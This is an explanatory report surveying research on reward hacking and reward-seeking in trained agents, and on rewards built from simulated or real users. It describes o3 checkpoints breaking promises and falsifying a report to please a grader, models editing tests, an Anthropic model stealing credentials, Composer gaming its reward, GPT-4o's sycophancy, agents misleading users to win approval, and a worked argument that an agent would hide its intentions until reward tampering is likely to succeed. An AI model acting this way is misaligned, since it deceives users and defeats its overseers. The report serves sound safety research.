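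## Does training for completion teach models to serve the grader?

The cheating rates of finished agents don't show what caused the cheating. Even DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share a base model, differ in all their later training. Better evidence comes from researchers who trained models themselves or compared versions of one model saved at different points in training.

The claim that training for completion makes agents cheat can mean three things, any of which could happen without the others. Suppose the trip agent gets some of its passes by writing fake entries into the booking records. Training may make this more common because it earns reward. The agent may also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader checks and do that, so it would fake records under one grader and ask for approval under another. Or the cheating may spread, so that an agent that learned to fake bookings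 starts lying in work unrelated to travel.

### Cheats that earn reward

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on small grid puzzles that other researchers designed in 2017 to study safety. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, but it earns observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Stepping on that tile always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

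The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom on these puzzles, and their observed and hidden rewards did not show the gap that appeared later. After training, the two largest models earned about 22 points of observed reward in Boat Race by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile, but their hidden reward was about 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward.

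GiGPO, which improves credit assignment by comparing actions taken from the same state, gave the same result as GRPO in Absent Supervisor. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe policy, and a longer memory of past moves changed nothing. A larger model didn't remove the problem either. In Absent Supervisor, the gap was about 15 points for both the 7-billion and the 14-billion-parameter model, based on rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower for the larger one.

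They call these results a failure of exploration. That explanation fits Boat Race, where the highest possible observed reward is about 50 points, more than twice what the agents got. The agents never tried a full lap, so no method of assigning credit could reinforce one. The explanation fits Absent Supervisor less well. The largest model came close to the maximum observed reward there, which suggests that it avoided the forbidden tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it otherwise. More exploration wouldn't change that, because crossing the tile when the supervisor is absent earns a higher score.

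The prompts also left out the aim of each puzzle, so the agents had little guidance besides the reward. Çağatan and Zhao tested a much larger model that had not been trained on the puzzles. When they told it to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Some of the failure therefore comes from leaving out the aim, which users normally state.

Cheating can be much harder to produce in ordinary programming. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a faulty checking program that accepts it, while a secure one tests whether the solution really works. EleutherAI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.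 Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty checks had missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The same training can therefore leave two models about equally able to cheat but very different in how often they do it unasked. EleutherAI's comparison doesn't show why they differed.

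A small amount of bad data can introduce cheating that reinforcement learning then reinforces. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which one program checks whether the model's work passes the tests and another checks whether its mathematics is right. Models learned to cheat when only 1% of their fine-tuning demonstrations showed cheating. The cheating returned during later reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of problem.

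This fits the way GRPO works. With groups of eight attempts, an agent that cheats in one attempt in 10,000 produces a cheat to reinforce in less than 0.1% of groups, while an agent that cheats in one attempt in 100 produces one in about 8%. Developers often fine-tune new models on the output of older ones, so a few unnoticed cheats in that output could have a large effect later.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

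When the grader rewards what users want, an agent that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards instead of on what users or developers want. Reward hacking doesn't require such beliefs. An agent can go in circles to collect points without any notion of a grader, and a coding model can learn to skip difficult tests as a habit. A reward-seeker would stop skipping tests if it came to believe that the grader no longer rewarded it. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They also count the scorer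 of a benchmark or a monitor in everyday use as a grader.

Reading a model's reasoning can miss behaviour that serves the grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Testing models by stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because models can recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that.

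The researchers instead changed what the model had learned. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals. Half describe a grader that rewards one style of code, and half describe another party, such as users, that prefers the opposite style.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
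3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each copy uses the style.

The styles have no right answer. One choice is between two ways of building a list in Python, list comprehensions and for-loops. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of attempts with style $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ doesn't, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

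If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed users' preferences instead, and near zero if it followed neither. For averages, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, because a rate near 0% can't fall much further and a rate near 100% can't rise much further.

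The second party is included because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials without it, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions. The documents also describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

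Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger GPT-OSS model, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, however, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it makes a small gap in the grader's favour weak evidence that a model was trained to please the grader.

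### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, two directions and the six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

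On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints might be better at learning from documents, but if that were the whole explanation, all the gaps should have grown.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their Broken Promises task, the agent needs a restricted tool to finish, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The researchers trained one copy of each checkpoint on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

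| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. The researchers picked that transcript because it was striking, but the pattern in the rates also appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

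The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had learned from any of these documents, so the documents about completion didn't teach it to lie, but the documents about an honest grader did make it stop. The late checkpoint could therefore keep its word, and whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader's rewards. It kept its word even when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done no matter what.

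If the trip agent seeks reward, adding a consent check to its score would be less reliable than it looks. The agent would learn during training to ask before buying, but whether it asked a real user would depend on whether it expected a similar check after deployment.

The o3 results come from a single run of an older model line. OpenAI had not yet given these checkpoints safety training, so their rates don't describe the o3 that people used. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and Broken Promises, but mixed on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on a set of realistic programming exercises. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers found that models used the implanted information less reliably in complex settings. Each rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other,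 but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that scoring outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. They had no comparable run with another kind of reward, so their results can't separate the effect of scoring only the outcome from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### Training a model to cheat

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, connect cheating more directly to reward-seeking. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where a model could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared each one with its original version. These are the average gaps in the grader's favour for the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks:

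| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Neither the documents nor the Python tasks involved editing test files. The cheating models had evidently learned something broader than a single way to cheat, since they also adjusted their coding style to suit the grader. The size of the effect depends on the model, as it did in EleutherAI's experiments. On Broken Promises, the Kimi model that had learned to cheat showed a smaller gap than the original model, or even a negative one, though those estimates are very uncertain.

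This comparison lacks a control to isolate what caused the change. Redwood's models learned to cheat, but they also had more reinforcement learning on code than the originals. A third version, trained for equally long on tasks with secure tests, would show how much of the change comes from learning to cheat.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Following the grader's preference in loops is still far from sabotage. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) showed that reward hacking can have this effect. Models that earned reward for behaviour their developers didn't intend behaved worse on prompts unlike those in their training.

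Højmark and colleagues attribute the effect to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, partly reduces the effect. This supports their explanation, because the model practises the same cheat with or without the prompt, and only the cheat's apparent meaning changes.

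The training set in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) contains 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by copying the expected answers into the code. Other models train on a version with these loopholes closed, a control that the Redwood comparison lacks. A difference between the two groups therefore points to the cheating rather than to reinforcement learning in general. Fine-tuning on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment.

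That failure may also matter for Højmark and colleagues' method, which relies on the same kind of documents. If the documents change a model's beliefs only superficially, the method could miss reward-seeking that firmer beliefs would reveal. The method is less likely to have produced a spurious change at o3's late checkpoint, where the documents had a very large effect.

When the tests are wrong, cheating is the main way to earn any reward, so *Shallow Beliefs* examines an extreme case. In ordinary training, most passes may be honest, and it is unclear how much cheating must be rewarded before a model's other behaviour suffers. Developers can still create similar conditions by accident, as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro show. Khalifa and Khan's result is milder, because they found that cheating spread to other kinds of task, not that it led to lying or sabotage.

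### Would an agent want the reward itself?

An older worry, which goes further than any of these experiments, is that a capable agent would come to value the reward signal and take control of whatever produces it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from an ambiguity in the agent's evidence. Every time people reward an agent for a good result, the world improves in their view and the reward arrives. The agent could conclude that its goal is to make the reward arrive, and no observation can prove it wrong. It would then have a reason to interfere with the reward directly.

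In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop this argument further. The reward is in practice a number in a computer's memory, and a capable agent may be able to reach that computer, although in theory the source of the reward lies outside the agent's world. An agent that understands how it is trained can see that changing the number would earn it the maximum reward at every step, even on tasks it can't do. They compare it to a grizzly bear that did tricks for fish as a cub and then realises that it can take the fish.

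People would try to stop such an agent, so the argument also implies that it would wait until tampering was likely to work. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.7 per task for honest work, successful tampering would raise this to 1 per task from then on, and a failed attempt would lead to shutdown and no further reward. Over a long future, tampering yields more expected reward only if its chance of success is above 70%. Until then, the agent does better by behaving well and hiding its intentions.

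Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to policy in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argue that tests are unlikely to reveal such tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, so governments should not allow developers to build these agents.

Turner (2022) disputes the premise in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it, rather than something the agent receives and enjoys. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its responses to rubbish and bins, because those responses came before the reward.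 Training hasn't strengthened pressing its own reward button, because the robot has never done so.

The gradient formula for trajectories supports this part of the argument, because an action the agent never took contributes nothing to the gradient. In Boat Race, for example, a policy with more than twice the reward had no influence on agents that never tried it. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward generally assume that the agent explores far more than any real agent could.

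Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. He points out that evolution selected for reproduction, yet people don't mainly value spreading their genes. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as reaching the goal. He adds that an agent that cares about tidy rooms would have a reason not to press the button, because doing so might change what the agent cares about.

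Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent would probably have no chance to tamper during training, but they claim that a smart enough agent would later work out that it could tamper and generalise to doing so. So the disagreement is more about how a trained model extends what it has learned to a new situation than about the mathematics of the update.

Pretraining matters to that disagreement because language models have already read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. If a model reasons about what the grader will reward and then passes, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else the model wrote. Turner's own account of how reward works therefore allows reward-seeking to develop, and the o3 checkpoints suggest that it did. The checkpoints also acted on preferences they had only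 read about, which a fixed set of rewarded habits wouldn't explain.

But those checkpoints weren't shown to be reward optimizers in Turner's sense. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it did so to finish the task. A closer example comes from a test in which the user asks for an odd number, but the prompt reveals that the grader rewards even ones. In one hand-picked transcript, a late o3 checkpoint dismissed the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. One transcript can't show that a model does this reliably, and giving an even number is far less extreme than seizing the computer that stores the score.

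The usual training objective also has a shorter time horizon than the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe. It counts only reward within one attempt, not anything the agent arranges to receive afterwards. An agent could still generalise to longer plans, but the objective doesn't directly reward them. Longer attempts, or training that continues while an agent is in use, would weaken the protection that the shorter horizon provides.

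Researchers also haven't settled whether tests could reveal a true reward optimizer. Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs so that it won't recognise the test, which partly answers Cohen and colleagues' pessimism. But they doubt the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been changed and hide the behaviour the researchers are looking for.

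## Can the user's wishes be made part of the reward?

To reward an agent for serving its user, developers need a person or program to play that user during training, and AppWorld doesn't provide one. Developers often add a simulated user, which is a language model given information that the agent has to find out.

### A customer with no say in the score

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents with GPT-4o playing the customer. They used GRPO on 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, with eight attempts per task and at most 30 turns per attempt. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, regardless of the customer's opinion.

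Many rewards for tool use include points for correct formatting, choosing the expected tool or making calls that run without errors. Zhao and colleagues left these out. They argue that an agent then can't gain reward from the form of its calls and is free to try any conversation that leads to the right result. This protects against gaming the intermediate steps, but not against faults in the final check, such as τ-bench's impossible tasks, which an agent can pass by doing nothing.

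These are the success rates for the model with 32 billion parameters:

| Test | Untrained | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| τ²-bench, telecoms | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

τ-bench's standard test also has 165 tasks in these two areas, so the first two rows almost certainly measure the agent on tasks it had practised. Telecoms was new to it, and there it finished only 3.5 points above the untrained model.

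The simulated customer does give the agent a reason to ask some questions. If GPT-4o, playing the customer, is instructed to refuse non-refundable fares, an agent that buys one without asking leaves the wrong booking in the database and fails. If the customer would have agreed, the agent passes whether or not it asked. The reward therefore measures whether the agent met the customer's preferences better than it measures whether the agent got consent.

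Zhao and colleagues also narrowed τ-bench's reward. The benchmark fails an agent that leaves out a required fact, such as how many items are in stock. They dropped this check because it interfered with learning correct tool use, so their agent could earn full reward without answering the customer's question. Agents also handed fewer customers over to a human as training went on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents were relying less on tools that contribute little, and an agent that can solve more problems should hand over fewer customers. But a handover earns reward only when the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so the reward would discourage handovers even when the customer needed a person.

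### Scoring a reply by what follows

With one score at the end, a good early question gets credit only indirectly. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead estimated how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including reply $m_j$, and $g$ is the user's goal, the reward for that reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big],$$

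where $f$ is one way the conversation could continue. To estimate the average, the software has a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, carry on the conversation for a few more turns, and repeats this several times. It then scores each complete conversation with

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J.$$

$S$ is the task score, such as the share of tests a program passes. $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token. $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant was.

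Suppose a user asks for a flight without naming an airport. If the assistant picks an airport, the simulated conversations might average a task score of 0.4, a token penalty of 0.3 and a rating of 0.5, for a total of 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6. If it asks the user first, they might average 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, for a total of 1.3. If the question were scored without simulating the rest of the conversation, its task score would be 0 because it contains no flight.

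Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It passed 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the same model when only prompted to ask questions, and its accuracy on hard maths problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. These gains are modest. Engagement scores rose much more, as expected, since the reward includes them.

The test with people is more persuasive. In it, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Training increased satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the untrained one, and 15.6% less than with the model prompted to ask questions, which tended to repeat itself.

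Some people complained that the trained assistant also asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar side effect in a newer model, which asked needless questions in unrelated conversations after training with simulated users who withheld information. The developers added penalties that reduced these questions.

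### Putting a price on questions

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, included the user's effort in the reward explicitly. They rewrote detailed programming and research tasks as vague requests, cutting the programming ones from 194 words to 11 on average. The simulated user had the full version and one of 20 preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions. The reward was

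$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}.$$

An agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy, meaning the full version contained the answers. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do research. It gained another 0.05 for following the preference and was penalized for violating it.

In one test the agent had to find the functions in a codebase that needed changing:

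| Training | Score for finding the functions | Sessions with little effort for the user | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone made the agent worse at following preferences, by 12 points here and 17 on the research tasks. This is direct evidence that rewarding completion can worsen behaviour the reward doesn't measure. Adding the other two rewards reversed the decline while barely lowering the task score.

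The penalties mattered more than the bonuses. In early trials without either, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and only about half were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. Adding the bonuses raised it to 1.10, with 93% good.

Results with real programmers were more mixed. Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers work through 300 sessions with three agents. The programmers rated the trained agent 3.75 overall and the untrained one 3.45, although the two solved nearly the same share of problems (71% and 70%). The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79%. But it also asked more hard questions than the other agents did, and people reported more effort, so the simulator's estimates of what people find easy were evidently wrong.

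In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded progress during the conversation in several simulated settings, including travel booking. In their best version, the score for an attempt was $\sum_j \gamma^{j-1} r_j$, where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, so early progress counted for more. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.57 on travel booking, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o. Discounting later rewards in this way discourages an agent from asking the user a tedious number of questions. It would also slightly discourage the trip agent from asking permission, since the question makes no measurable progress and delays any progress that follows.

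Work from 2026 focuses on which questions to reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability a reference model assigns to the correct answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also considers whether users can realistically answer, and its small question-writing model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that allowing a moderate number of questions raised success on shop and airline tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more only added steps.

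Like a reward for completion, these methods favour asking which Friday the user means over asking for consent, because the user will probably agree, and that answer tells the agent little about which flight to book. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead compares the burden of a question with the improvement in task reward the agent can expect from the answer. It also finds that asking isn't always efficient when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. A mistake with a non-refundable ticket is harder to correct, but the agent would account for that only if the task reward included the loss.

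### The trip with two new weights

The trip-booking reward can include both consent and the cost of questions:

$$R = S - aU - cQ.$$

$S$ is the old pass-or-fail score. $U$ is 1 if the agent buys something non-refundable without approval, and $Q$ is the number of questions it asks. The weights $a$ and $c$ set the penalties for an unapproved purchase and for each question.

Suppose the agent could learn any of four policies:

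| Policy | Trips completed | Attempts with an unapproved purchase | Questions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 70% | 60% | 0 |
| Ask before non-refundable purchases | 55% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Ask about everything | 57% | 0% | 2 |
| Take only refundable fares | 40% | 0% | 0 |

Buying at once has an expected reward of $0.70 - 0.6a$, and asking before non-refundable purchases has $0.55 - 0.6c$. The best policy changes with the weights:

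| $a$ | $c$ | Buy at once | Ask if non-refundable | Ask about everything | Refundable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | **0.58** | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.57** | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | **0.52** | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.03 | **0.40** |

A penalty of 0.2 doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the extra completed trips add more reward than the penalty removes. With a larger penalty and no deduction for questions, the agent earns the most reward by asking about everything. If the deduction is too large, the agent ignores the cheaper fares to avoid asking. The policy most users would want earns the most reward when the deduction for a question, $c$, is between about 0.014 and 0.25 and the penalty, $a$, exceeds $c + 0.25$.

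The training process may still not find that policy. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.05$, an agent that finishes the trip by buying a non-refundable fare without asking gets 0.5. An agent that asks gets 0.95 if it then completes the trip and −0.05 if it doesn't, so asking has the higher expected reward only if the agent completes more than 55% of those trips. Early in training, an agent that handles delays badly may complete fewer than that and learn to stop asking before it has learned to ask well. In the group of eight attempts used earlier to illustrate GRPO, the unapproved purchase would still have a positive advantage, +0.45 instead of +1.29.

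The new reward also undervalues an honest failure. An agent might ask for approval, see the fare rise past the budget while it waits, and report back. It would score −0.05, while an agent that bought without approval would score 0.5. The penalty for an unapproved purchase would have to exceed 1.05 for the honest failure to score higher.

No single pair of penalty weights suits everyone, since a student may put up with more questions than a business traveller would to avoid losing 200 euros. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) partly solves this by training one model with the penalty weights written in the prompt. The model can then adjust how readily it asks questions, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

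### Simulated users are too easy to please

All these rewards depend on the simulated user behaving like a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team that included many of the researchers who had trained agents to weigh users' effort, tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

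Simulated customers gave more details at once than people did and seldom lost patience. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. An agent trained with GPT-4o as its customer, as in MUA-RL, would get little practice with someone who writes "need to change my flight" and then complains about the fee.

People also disagreed with the automatic score. They judged 33% of passing conversations to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of failing ones to be successful. The participants were acting out assigned roles and some of the tasks are faulty, so their verdicts aren't fully reliable either. Replacing the score with a simulated customer's opinion wouldn't solve the problem, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the conversations more generously than people did.

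Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much a poor simulator matters. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. When the simulator was a model prompted to play a user, training raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

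CollabLLM also used a prompted simulator, yet people liked the result. Its larger assistant or different reward could explain this. Suh and colleagues also found that a larger simulator brought a significant gain only when it was trained on human messages. Simulators trained this way aren't ready for booking agents, however. On τ-bench, the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tried resembled people less than the best general models did, apparently because they struggled with complex instructions.

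Agents can exploit a simulated user's quirks too. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent whose training reward rose while its competence at the task fell, because it had adapted to one simulated user. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. The simulators can also learn to cheat. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained to sound natural evaded a fixed detector within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns.

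### Learning from real reactions

Training on real users' reactions removes the need to simulate users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions, and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

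Cursor's model, Composer, also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer avoided negative rewards by learning to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The trip agent has a similar incentive to ask when questions carry no penalty, but Composer's questions also kept it from being penalized for a bad edit.

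Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible when a model stops editing, but less plausible when it weakens a test, because users may not notice.

### Approval now and regret later

Users can also approve of the wrong things. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later judged that this reward may have contributed, in combination with other changes that had each looked beneficial. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

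A consent check can similarly reward an agent for misleading the user. The trip agent could get a purchase approved by claiming that the fare is about to rise, or by leaving out that the ticket is non-refundable. One environment in UserRL rewards an agent for changing a simulated user's mind, a skill that would help it get approval whether or not the purchase suited the user. A stricter check could require the agent to state the price and terms accurately before asking for approval.

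Some harm appears only after the user has given a rating. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this for chatbots that advise on purchases. After a user, or a language model standing in for one, decides what to buy, another model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the features the user needed. The user or stand-in then rates the advice knowing this outcome, so the chatbot gains less from raising false hopes.

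The rating can reflect only outcomes that the simulation includes. Most people who buy a non-refundable ticket take the trip and never regret the purchase, but those who have to cancel lose the fare. To teach the agent about that loss, the simulation would have to cancel some trips, about as often as real trips are cancelled.

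## Which changes to training narrow the gap?

Process rewards, BudgetMix RL and rewards based on users' reactions change what an agent earns reward for. Developers can also keep the existing score and make it harder to cheat, or limit what the agent learns from cheats that still succeed.

### Closing the loopholes

In a further experiment on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman hardened the environment without changing the agents. The new version randomised intermediate results, checked every step, protected the grader's files, rejected malformed output and let the agent read fewer files. Averaged over all the models, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. Task success fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stricter boundaries around the grader reduced exploits by 41.5% on their own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

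In one task, an agent has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data beside the log and copied the list of answers from it in two calls. Without that folder, o3 searched the log for the records.

NIST says that tasks and graders, in both training and testing, must capture what their designer intended and resist gaming. It counts any solution that violates that intent as cheating, whether or not the solution breaks a stated rule. This standard suits training too, because an update reinforces a rewarded shortcut even if nobody thought to forbid it. NIST's examples include agents that found fixes in later versions of the code they were repairing. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, models that had been searching for answers there scored about 15% lower.

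Thaman didn't retrain the agents, so the hardening removed opportunities to cheat but didn't necessarily make any model less willing to cheat. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable, and the model learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it also stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, which it never did before this training.

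In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic tested this model on a simplified version of a real attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's released models never did. The released models had also had extensive reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning in general probably isn't the cause. But they had also had other safety training, and the cheating model probably had less of it.

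Qi and colleagues' model also behaved well in tests without a clear grader, so a developer relying on ordinary safety tests could have missed the problem. Repairing the environments before training is therefore more important. Repair takes staff time, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as tasks become more complex and models find subtler exploits.

### What to do with a flagged attempt

Developers can use a monitor to look for cheating that the repairs didn't prevent. The monitor can be a language model that reads each attempt, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Developers then have to decide what to do with the attempts it flags.

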